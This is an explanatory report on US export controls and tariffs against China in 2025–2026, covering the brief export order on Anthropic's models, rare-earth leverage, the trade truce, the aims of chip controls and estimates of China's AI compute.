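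The US government's first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model came in June 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On 12 June it ordered the American developer Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 is the same underlying model with safeguards for public use. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Export law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer rather than try to separate users by nationality.

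The government believed that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identifies Amazon as the source of the finding. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

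On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos to some American organisations, and on 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

The diffusion rule restricted sending model weights abroad. The June order was broader in one respect, because it restricted the use of a model whose weights never left Anthropic's control. In November BIS removed the diffusion rule, including its control on weights, and no general licence requirement for weights has replaced it. The June order, a letter to one company that lasted 18 days, therefore remains the only export control that Washington is known to have enforced against a frontier model.

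## Tariffs, mineral bans and the truce

An export control takes away something a company needs to make its product, while a tariff reduces the company's sales by making the product more expensive for foreign customers. A Chinese company that sells a tenth of its output to Americans can lose no more than that tenth to American tariffs, and it can look for buyers elsewhere. But losing a part that makes up 1% of its costs can stop all of its production if nobody else supplies that part.

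### A chipmaker and an AI developer

Chinese factories make older-generation chips, at 28 nanometres or above, for cars and household appliances. Few of these chips enter the United States on their own. Most arrive inside finished products, and US customs taxes the product rather than its parts. If a $60 Chinese printer contains a $1 chip, the importer pays the printer rate on the whole $60 and never pays the chip rate. Tariffs on printers and appliances therefore hurt the chip factories more than tariffs on chips do, because the makers of those products order fewer chips, but the factories keep their customers inside China.

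Losing foreign machinery would be worse. The factory couldn't expand, and its output would fall as its machines wore out, however many customers it had. US controls target finer processes, so they have mostly spared such factories. That could change under the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

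Tariffs barely affect Chinese AI developers' sales, because they sell access to their models over the internet, mostly to users in China, and no goods cross a border. But chip controls limit the size of the models they can train and the number of users they can serve. A broad American tariff on AI chips could even help them, because their American competitors import chips from Taiwan and would pay more for them.

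### From Section 301 to the emergency tariffs

The United States imposed the first tariffs of the dispute under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) impose tariffs after an investigation finds that another country's practices are unreasonable and burden American commerce. In March 2018 USTR concluded that China pressed foreign companies to hand over technology and helped Chinese firms to buy or steal it. That July, the United States put 25% tariffs on $34 billion of Chinese goods, many from sectors named in Made in China 2025. A second list in August added chips. The Biden administration kept these tariffs and doubled the rate on Chinese chips to 50% from January 2025.

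In 2025 President Trump began imposing tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which required him only to declare an emergency. He imposed a 10% tariff on Chinese goods in February over the trade in fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, and doubled it in March. In April he added a "reciprocal" tariff and China retaliated. Within days, the new American tariffs had reached 145% and the Chinese ones 125%.

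Trump soon exempted phones, computers and chips from the reciprocal tariff because American companies had few other places to buy some of them. At talks in Geneva in May, each side cut its tariffs by 115 percentage points and kept 10%, according to the White House. The separate fentanyl tariff stayed in place, so the new American tariffs still totaled 30%.

### China's mineral controls

China buys too little from the United States to match American tariffs dollar for dollar, but it has more power over American companies as a supplier. It began requiring export licences for gallium, germanium and graphite in 2023 and for antimony in 2024. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

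Under the relevant clause, China will "in principle" not permit these exports, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The clause also covers superhard materials, such as synthetic diamond for cutting tools, and requires stricter checks on the buyers and uses of graphite.

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which are used in strong, compact magnets for motors. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced the reciprocal tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures. The requirement applied to buyers in every country.

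In October 2025 China added five rare earths to its export controls and copied the American foreign direct product rule. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of its value. Beijing planned to review applications case by case if the materials were for chips at 14 nanometres or below. A Taiwanese factory could therefore have needed permission from both Washington and Beijing.

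The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* gives US Geological Survey estimates of China's 2025 share of several of these materials. The rare-earth shares in the table are rounded 2024 figures.

| Material | China's share of world production | Some uses | Extra restriction now suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 99% of primary, low-purity metal | Radar, radio chips, fast chargers | Ban on exports to the US |
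| Germanium | Largest producer; no share given | Optical fibre, infrared lenses | Ban on exports to the US |
| Antimony | 36% of mining | Ammunition, flame retardants | Ban on exports to the US |
| Graphite | About 80% of natural graphite | Batteries | Stricter checks on US buyers |
| Rare earths | About 70% of mining, 90% of refining | Magnets, chipmaking tools | The October 2025 controls |

### Why the controls gave Beijing leverage

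A high share of a material's production gives a country leverage only if buyers can't replace the material quickly and would lose far more without it than they normally pay for it. Rare-earth magnets meet both conditions. China can refuse an export licence in a day, but replacing its supply requires new mines and refineries that take years to build. An electric car's motor contains one or two kilograms of the magnets, worth very roughly $100, and the car doesn't run without them. In May 2025 Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week because it was short of magnets.

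Gallium is also hard to replace, because producers extract it in tiny amounts while refining aluminium ore, so a higher price doesn't lead anyone to open a gallium mine. Antimony gives China less power, because other countries mine nearly two thirds of it. Some antimony also got around the ban, and in early 2025 American buyers received unusually large shipments through Thailand and Mexico.

Washington's concessions are the best evidence that China's rare earth controls worked. In late May 2025 the US blocked sales of chip design software to China, partly because rare earths were arriving slowly. It lifted the restriction in July, after Beijing agreed to speed up export licences. That month the US also said it would let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described as part of the deal over magnets.

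The pattern repeated in autumn 2025. BIS issued its 50% rule on subsidiaries in September, China announced its wider rare-earth controls in October, and both governments then suspended these measures. Trump had also threatened an additional 100% tariff, so Beijing had its own reasons to settle. But the United States suspended an export control, a concession China had never won with tariffs alone. Washington had long described such controls as a matter of national security rather than trade.

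### The Busan truce

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to the truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The United States cut its fentanyl tariff by 10 percentage points, kept the higher reciprocal tariffs on hold for a year and delayed the 50% rule, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. China suspended its October rare-earth controls and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. It also promised to buy soybeans and act against the trade in fentanyl ingredients.

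The two governments described the mineral terms differently. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China had agreed to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. Beijing announced only a one-year suspension of particular measures. It also promised general licences, which cover repeated shipments to American users, according to Outlook Business' *China to End Rare Earths Export Controls, Probes on US Companies*. But the licensing system remained in place, including the April 2025 rules on seven rare earths. China also still forbids exports to the US military, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research organisation, told VOA.

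Chinese officials can therefore slow deliveries without breaking the truce. American officials were still complaining of shortfalls in September 2026, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). *US-China-Handelsfrieden* (2026), from the German investor site Aktiencheck, cites trade figures showing that China exported a record 41,892 tonnes of magnets from January to August 2026. Only 9.6% went to the United States, the lowest share in the series. The figures don't show how much of the low share was due to slow licensing and how much to American buyers finding other suppliers. American defence contractors have had a strong reason to find other suppliers, because US law bars them from using Chinese magnets from 1 January 2027.

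Most of the truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026, but both governments extended it by two months. China's additional 24% tariff on American goods remains suspended until 10 January 2027, while its 10% tariff stays in force, according to Yicai Global's *China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months*. The pause on the October rare-earth controls and the American suspension of the 50% rule also end that day. The ban on gallium, germanium and antimony would return on 28 January.

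### The Supreme Court and the replacement tariffs

The American side of the truce changed in February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The decision didn't affect the 2018 tariffs, which rest on Section 301, or export controls, which have a separate legal basis.

The administration began rebuilding its tariffs under other laws. It first used Section 122 of the Trade Act, which allows a tariff for up to 150 days. In July 2026 it imposed Section 301 duties of 10% to 12.5% on many countries for failing to keep out goods made with forced labour. Importers are challenging these duties at the Court of International Trade, partly because USTR wrote a single report for all the countries, according to Steptoe's *USTR Releases Its Preliminary Determination In Its Section 301 Structural Excess Capacity* (2026).

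On 25 November USTR proposed another set of tariffs, on 14 economies that it accuses of subsidising more factories than the market needs. Its report on China cites 22 sectors, including semiconductors, robotics and telecommunications, but the tariff would apply to nearly all Chinese goods. National Law Review gives the main rate as up to 20%, or up to 40% if USTR considers talks or China's existing commitments unsatisfactory. The forced-labour duty counts towards the 20%, so Steptoe puts the increase at up to 10 percentage points. The new tariff would be added to the 2018 tariffs.

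The law firm Hunton shows that the main rate would restore the 20% rate on Chinese goods under the emergency tariffs after Busan. USTR ties the rate to the truce, which lets Washington present the proposal as a return to agreed terms. China's commerce ministry called for renewed dialogue and reserved the right to respond.

USTR will hold hearings from 25 January 2027, after the truce is due to expire, and hasn't set a date for collecting the tariff. According to Fakti.bg's *New US Tariffs Threaten Truce with China*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, collection is expected to start in February or March. The article also cites a Yale Budget Lab estimate that the proposals for all 14 economies would raise the average American tariff from 11.4% to 13.9%.

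### Which chip tariffs are in force

Two American tariffs specifically on chips are in force, and two more are planned. The November proposal, in the last row, covers Chinese goods generally.

| Tariff | Rate | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from China, under the 2018 Section 301 action | 50% | In force since January 2025 |
| Certain advanced AI chips from any country, under Section 232 | 25% | In force since January 2026 |
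| Older-generation chips from China, under a separate Section 301 action | 0%, then a rate not yet set | Due to rise in June 2027 |
| Most chips from any country, under Section 232 | Not announced | Planned |
| Chinese goods generally, under the November 2026 proposal | Up to 20%, or 40% as an alternative | Proposed |

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security. The 25% duty on advanced chips imposed under it covers few imports, because chips for American data centres are exempt, but it does cover Nvidia's H200s bound for China. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, and the US government requires them to pass through the United States for testing, so the duty applies before they are shipped on to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but this arrangement has much the same effect as one. This is the only American tariff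 that directly raises Chinese AI developers' costs, though Beijing also limits H200 imports.

The broader Section 232 tariff has been pending for months. In September 2026, Lutnick promised a "targeted" policy with no duty for companies that manufacture in the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). In late November, the Taiwanese government said Washington still hadn't published the rate, according to UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*. Taiwan has negotiated a duty-free quota for chips and a maximum of 15% on the rest, so even this tariff should cost American AI companies less than its headline rate.

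The November proposal may treat Chinese chips more harshly than chips from other economies. Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t* reports broad exemptions for technology, but National Law Review and Steptoe both find that the exemptions in the notice on China are much narrower. That notice doesn't exempt goods already subject to a Section 232 duty, and many goods that would enter free from the other 13 economies would face a tariff of up to 10% if they came from China.

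### Three summits without a settlement on chips

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. In Beijing in May they agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). They also created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment as permanent channels for negotiation.

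When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed in principle to lower tariffs on $30 billion of "non-sensitive" goods in each direction. The Tribune's *US, China agree on favourable tariff for $30 bn non-sensitive goods*, which summarises the White House account, lists toys, small appliances and car seats on one side and farm goods and medical devices on the other. The deal was never likely to include advanced chips. The governments also set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what Trump calls "super intelligence", and left technology restrictions to later talks. China said the two-month extension of the truce gave negotiators room to make progress, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

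BIS announced its rule on rented computing three days before the leaders' talks in Shenzhen in November. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the rule violated understandings between Trump and Xi. Neither government has published any understanding between the leaders about chips. CNA found no mention of chips in China's account of the Shenzhen talks. That account quotes Xi as saying the two sides should prevent escalation and manage differences they can't yet resolve.

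Trump said at a press conference on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, though he added that China would then make its own, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had told Fox News that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, might go to China in two or three years, once better ones existed. He also said that he and Xi would set "joint guardrails" on AI, without giving details. China's account includes a pledge to cooperate on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

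Trump's cabinet disagrees about chip exports, which is part of the difficulty. Lutnick favours selling American chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has complained that the Commerce Department is too slow to restrict such sales. Beijing can't be sure that a promise from one would bind the other.

### New controls before the Miami meeting

On 30 November China announced export controls on advanced legged robots, their joints and related software, starting on 29 December. The official reason, reported in Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), is that armies could use the robots for reconnaissance and bomb disposal. The rules apply to machines that meet several thresholds, such as a speed of at least 20 kilometres an hour, according to The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology*.

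Chinese companies shipped 97% of the world's humanoid robots in the first three quarters of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns*. That is nearly as high as China's share of gallium, but the robots give Beijing less leverage for now. Most go to researchers and other robot makers, so a refused licence would delay experiments rather than stop a car factory. Refusing licences could also cost Chinese makers a lot of sales, since Unitree, one of the largest, earns more than 40% of its revenue abroad. The controls on joints may matter more if American robot makers come to depend on Chinese parts.

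Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Aktiencheck's *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026). That leaves less than four weeks before the 50% rule and the October rare-earth controls return, unless the two governments extend the suspensions again.

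## What it would mean for the restrictions to work

Washington treated an export control as something to trade when it suspended the 50% rule in exchange for rare earths. The officials who designed the chip controls in 2022 had other purposes. Sullivan, national security adviser at the time, has since written in Foreign Affairs that Washington needs "a clear definition of success" in its rivalry with China. American officials have offered at least four definitions, and a policy that meets one can prevent the US from meeting another.

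### Four aims

Officials usually justify the controls as a way to keep American technology out of the Chinese armed forces. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, opposed sales of Nvidia's H20 on this ground in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Slotkin (2025) argued that every chip sent to China narrows the gap between the two militaries, and compared the sales to giving the Soviet Union nuclear material. For this aim, who uses the chips matters more than how many reach China. If a weapons laboratory gets a few thousand, the controls have failed, even if China's chatbots are years behind American ones.

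A broader aim is to keep the largest possible lead in AI and chips. *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) calls the earlier, less ambitious policy a "sliding scale". Under a sliding scale, the US allows exports of an older chip each time a new American chip comes out, so China advances at the same pace a few years behind. Under a fixed limit, such as the one BIS set in 2022, the gap between the best chip and the best exportable chip widens as American chips improve.

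BIS moved back towards a sliding scale in January 2026, when it began considering licences for the H200. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, said export controls "should evolve with changes in technology", according to Financial Express.

China can make progress and still fall further behind. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip, and Beijing presented such phones as evidence that Chinese companies were out-innovating the controls. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said the controls were working because the chip was "years behind what we have in the United States", as CEPA, a Washington research institute, reported. The phone could support both claims because Beijing was judging China's progress, while Raimondo was judging how far it remained behind the United States.

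Lutnick has described a different aim, keeping Chinese companies dependent on American products. In July 2025 he said the United States should sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", according to NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks*. A complete ban defeats this aim, because developers who write software for Nvidia's chips have a reason to buy the next ones. Selling also leaves Washington the option of cutting off supply later. Kessler made a milder case for sales, saying that controlled H200 exports would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

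Lutnick also made the H20 a means of winning concessions by tying it to the rare-earth talks. That works only if Washington is willing to lift the control. Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July 2026 that export controls had become "a bargaining chip". AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) also reported that Washington had held back additions to the Entity List to avoid tension with Beijing. A bill called the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block licences for advanced chips, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. It would protect the American lead from a president who wanted a deal, but it would also give him less to offer Beijing.

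China's Commerce Ministry rejects the security rationale. After the December 2024 controls, it accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security too far and abusing export controls. Chinese experts repeated the charge in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) and said American pressure could speed up the shift to domestic chips.

### One set of licences, judged four ways

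By November 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the export of 879,868 H200-class chips to China, some of them for companies that the Pentagon ties to the Chinese military, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). That is enough chips for about 430 clusters the size of the one that trained DeepSeek's V3.

| Aim | What counts as success | What the licences would mean if all the chips arrived |
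|---|---|---|
| Deny the military | The armed forces and their suppliers can't use the chips | Failure, if any buyer shares chips or computing time with them |
| Keep the largest lead | The gap in AI is as wide as possible | Failure, because Chinese developers gain compute |
| Keep China dependent | Chinese developers go on building for American chips | Success, while they keep buying |
| Gain leverage | Beijing concedes something in return | Success only if it did, and Washington then has less left to offer |

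Approved chips don't always get delivered, however. About 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express. By keeping them out, Beijing limited both the damage to the American lead and the benefit to Nvidia's position in China.

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), has tried to combine two of the aims. In a letter to Lutnick, he proposed selling China only chips that are at most marginally better than the best it can make in commercial quantities (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). The United States would also hold China's total computing power to 10% of the US total. Chinese companies would then have a reason to buy American chips, but could never buy enough to catch up.

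Suppose American computing power equalled 10 million H100s, which would set China's limit at one million. If Chinese factories had supplied 400,000, the country could import another 600,000. Once they had supplied the full million, imports would have to stop, which would end the dependence. Washington could not enforce the limit on any chips China made beyond that.

### The argument for restriction

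The case for restricting chip sales has five premises.

1. Leading AI needs very large amounts of compute.
2. The United States and its allies control the supply of the best chips and of the machines that make them.
3. Export controls substantially reduce the compute that Chinese companies obtain.
4. Neither Chinese-made chips nor more efficient software makes up the difference in time.
5. The resulting lead is worth its cost in lost sales, strained alliances and Chinese retaliation.

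The argument depends on all five, but it doesn't require perfect enforcement. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington research group, told The Cipher Brief that the goal should be to make evasion "costly, risky, and limited in scale". The controls still reduce China's supply if smugglers replace a tenth of the lost chips, but the argument fails if they replace nearly all of them.

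Moolenaar's case on domestic chips is about volume. In another letter, written in July 2025 to oppose H20 sales, the House Select Committee on the CCP says that Nvidia can produce at a scale its Chinese competitors can't rival. A Chinese chip as good as the H20 would not be enough if Huawei could make only a fraction of the number Chinese companies wanted.

The dispute over efficiency is harder to settle. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* suggests that scarcity led Chinese engineers to innovate in ways that better-supplied American engineers had not. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources, but notes that DeepSeek still released a competitive model. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argues that a better-designed rule would have kept H800s from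 DeepSeek and left it with the far slower H20.

Efficient methods also help companies that have plenty of chips. Suppose an American developer has ten times the compute of a Chinese one. If a new method doubles what both can do with each chip, the ratio is still ten to one. To close the gap through efficiency alone, the Chinese developer would need more than three doublings that its rival couldn't copy. DeepSeek published many of its methods, which makes them easier to copy. But a tenfold advantage in compute doesn't make a model ten times as useful. If the American model's answers are only slightly better, customers may accept a cheaper Chinese model.

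James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington research group, says that advancing the frontier of AI takes ever more compute, while reaching any given level of ability takes less each year. In his view, China can remain a fast follower without becoming the leader. Whether that is good enough for China depends on whether AI mainly benefits the first country to reach a new level of ability or the one that uses existing models most widely.

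The last premise is partly a judgement about what a lead is for. Someone who expects AI to decide a war will accept greater losses from the restrictions than someone who expects it to improve office software. ITIF (2025), a Washington technology-policy institute, calls cutting American companies off from the entire Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease".

### The argument that restrictions backfire

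The opposing argument is about what Chinese buyers do with the money they can no longer spend on Nvidia's chips.

1. Chinese companies preferred foreign chips while they could buy them freely.
2. Denying them those chips gives domestic suppliers guaranteed customers.
3. The sales, together with state money, speed up the suppliers' progress.
4. Those suppliers catch up before the American lead has mattered.

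Besides revenue, the guaranteed customers give Chinese chip designers engineering help. When Alibaba's engineers adapt a model to a Chinese chip, they find faults that the designer can fix, and they write software that the next customer can use. While Nvidia's chips were freely available, few companies had a reason to do this work.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of this argument, and his company would gain if it were accepted. He said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. But he doesn't favour unlimited sales. Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology, but that America should get the most advanced chips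 first and have access to more of them than any other country.

Huang resigned in November 2026 amid a scandal over his affair with a former Megaspeed executive and returned 11 days later at Trump's urging, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Moolenaar and Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, questioned Huang and then accused him of "willful blindness" in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). They want Congress to pass export-control legislation by the end of the year. The scandal is a reason to examine Nvidia's compliance, but it is irrelevant to whether Huawei benefits from Nvidia's absence.

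People who don't sell chips make similar arguments. The economist Barry Eichengreen considers faster Chinese development a more serious threat than China's retaliation with rare earths (Eichengreen (2025)). Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, a New York institute, has advocated lifting the controls on memory chips and restricting only the most advanced processors, according to the Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*. The essay opposes this view and says that accounts of Chinese substitution exaggerate its pace and quality.

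The effect of restricting Nvidia's sales to China depends largely on whether Chinese chipmakers are short of customers or chipmaking equipment. If Huawei has chips it can't sell, keeping Nvidia out helps it. If Huawei already sells every chip that SMIC can make, new customers won't increase its output until SMIC can expand. In that case, imports from Nvidia would add to China's compute without taking sales from Huawei.

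Sanders thinks chipmaking machines are the main constraint, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that controls on this equipment were crucial to the American lead. A government could therefore accept Huang's argument about chips and still ban the sale of machines. Selling chips to China would take customers away from Huawei, and banning machine sales would limit how many chips Huawei could make for its remaining customers.

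Beijing's behaviour supports the premise about guaranteed customers. The authorities told technology companies to halt H20 orders after Lutnick's remark about addiction, which Chinese leaders found insulting, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*. The limits on H200 imports followed in 2026. Officials who give up useful chips to protect domestic suppliers presumably think the protection helps. But this weakens the case for lifting American controls, since Beijing can keep Nvidia out by itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that China will build its own chip industry whatever Washington does, and that selling it chips in the meantime gives it "a big boost", according to The Korea Times.

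### Slower now, faster later

The two arguments contradict each other only if they refer to the same period. In an invented example, China starts with 10 units of compute and adds 50% a year if it has free access to American chips. Under controls it starts with 4 units but adds 80% a year because its suppliers are protected. After three years it has 23 units under controls, compared with 34 without them. After five years it has about 76 units in either case, and after seven it has 245 units under controls, compared with 171 without them.

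The controls would appear to have worked in year three but to have backfired by year seven. The growth rates are also uncertain. If the protected suppliers grew by only 50% a year, China under controls would never catch up with where it would have been without them.

A temporary delay is most useful if something decisive happens during it. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* cites an article by Sullivan and Tal Feldman, who argue that many decisions about chip controls depend on how soon one expects superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. If superintelligence is close, a few years could determine who builds it first. If progress levels off, China will have time to build its own supply, and American companies will have lost a market in exchange for a short-lived advantage. Sullivan himself opposed loosening the controls, calling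 the decision "nuts".

Rasser also argues that controls give the United States and its allies time, and that the value of the controls depends on how they use it, for example by building factories or strengthening their alliances. A government that did neither would still bear the burden of the controls but gain little from the delay.

### Two Chinas

Chinese chipmakers have grown since the controls began, but they were already growing with heavy state support. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, a year before Made in China 2025 set its target for domestic supply. State spending on chips will total well over $150 billion between 2014 and 2030, according to a Semiconductor Industry Association analysis that The Cipher Brief cites. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from FDD, a hawkish Washington institute, says China's self-reliance policy is not a response to the chip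 controls.

Imagine two Chinas that are identical until 2018. Both have the fund, the target and the same engineers, but only one then faces American controls. Suppose domestic companies supply 5% of AI chips in both at the start, and by 2026 they supply 40% in the China under controls and 25% in the other. The controls have raised the domestic share by 15 percentage points. Comparing 2018 with 2026 in the first China alone would wrongly attribute the full 35-point increase to the controls.

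No one can observe China without the controls, so the 25% is a guess. Much of the disagreement between the two camps comes from this counterfactual problem. They can agree on every current figure and still disagree about what would have happened otherwise.

In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), the historian Christopher Miller describes how China might have developed without the restrictions. In his scenario, SMIC receives its first extreme-ultraviolet machine in 2019, probably buys many more, and becomes the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC. China today is far behind that scenario. Huang's argument implies a different one, in which Alibaba and Tencent keep buying from Nvidia and Huawei struggles to find customers. By that comparison, China now has a stronger domestic chip designer than it would have had without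 the restrictions.

Miller and Huang could both be partly right, because Miller is mostly describing factories and Huang is describing designers. Without controls, SMIC might have had better machines and Huawei might have had fewer buyers, so judging China's chip industry as a whole could obscure opposite effects on factories and designers.

Judging whether the restrictions worked requires comparing China with a hypothetical China that never expected to lose its suppliers. After the ZTE ban in 2018, even companies that could still buy American chips had a reason to test Chinese alternatives. Lifting the controls now would not remove that reason, so what Chinese companies bought afterwards would be poor evidence of what they would have bought without the dispute.

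Researchers can compare companies subject to the controls with similar companies that aren't, but the controls also affect the second group. Its members may receive new subsidies, win orders from customers who fear being restricted next, or lose engineers to a restricted rival. The comparison can therefore show how the controls changed one group relative to the other, but not how much larger or smaller the whole industry would have been without them.

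## How much computing power China can still reach

The case for restricting chip sales assumes that export controls substantially reduce the computing power Chinese companies obtain. Those companies have four sources: American chips bought legally, chips designed in China, capacity rented in data centres abroad, and smuggled chips. Nobody publishes a full count of any of them, so researchers estimate the amounts from company accounts, customs records, indictments and press reports.

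Most of these researchers convert every chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, explains this method in *AI Chip Owners*. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100 under this method. The conversion ignores memory, so it undervalues the H20 for running finished models. It may also overvalue Chinese chips, which don't always reach their advertised speed.

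### The stock in 2026

The technology newsletter ChinaTalk added up the four sources in April 2026. Its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives these figures, with 90% ranges.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Suppliers' accounts |
| Chips designed in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports and prospectuses |
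| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Known projects, scaled up for unknown ones |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million | Indictments and press reports |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

Just over half of the total came from renting and smuggling, for which the evidence is weakest. A second ChinaTalk writer instead estimated how much compute China's models need for training and for serving their users. This also came to 2.8 million, though the writer considers this method less precise than the first. The margins of error are so wide that the match could be luck.

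Estimates from later in the year are higher. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the stock at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, according to the Russian site ServerNews, which relays a South China Morning Post report. In ChinaTalk's newer model, from *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, roughly 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents make up a fifth of the supply, which implies a total of about 6 million.

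The market researcher IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur expect China's AI computing power to reach 2,576.5 exaflops in 2026 (Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*). An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. If they count 16-bit operations, that is the computing power of about 2.6 million H100s. The forecast probably leaves out rented machines in other countries, which would explain part of the difference from the American estimates.

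China's share of the world total also depends on what one counts. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production to estimate that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in China and 72% is in the United States. ChinaTalk's April total for China, which includes machines that Chinese companies rent elsewhere, was 14% of a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents. For training alone, the IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute as China.

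### Legal purchases before the H200

Nvidia sold China about 1.5 million H20s between late 2023 and April 2025, by ChinaTalk's count, equivalent to 224,000 H100s. In one year of earlier sales, Chinese companies bought about 116,000 H800s, each equivalent to one H100. Those H800s supplied about half as much computing power as all the H20s, with a thirteenth as many chips. The redesigned rule of October 2023 reduced the computing power China could get from each chip it bought.

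Chinese buyers have since turned to gaming and workstation graphics cards, which the estimates above leave out. They have bought more than a million this year, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Engineers mostly use the cards for simpler work, such as processing a user's prompt before a better chip generates the answer.

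### The H200

The largest legal addition to China's compute should have come from the H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed and more memory. The Institute for Progress warned that it would outperform any chip that Chinese companies could make. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and BIS published the terms on 15 January 2026. As Financial Express sets out, they replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, on several conditions:

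- Nvidia's shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of the quantity it shipped to American customers for use at home.
- The exports could not take production capacity away from American customers.
- Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips' performance and security.

Passing through the United States also made the chips subject to the 25% duty on advanced chips. The US government cleared ten buyers and approved nearly 880,000 H200-class chips, but the main obstacle proved to be China's government, which decided how many could enter the country.

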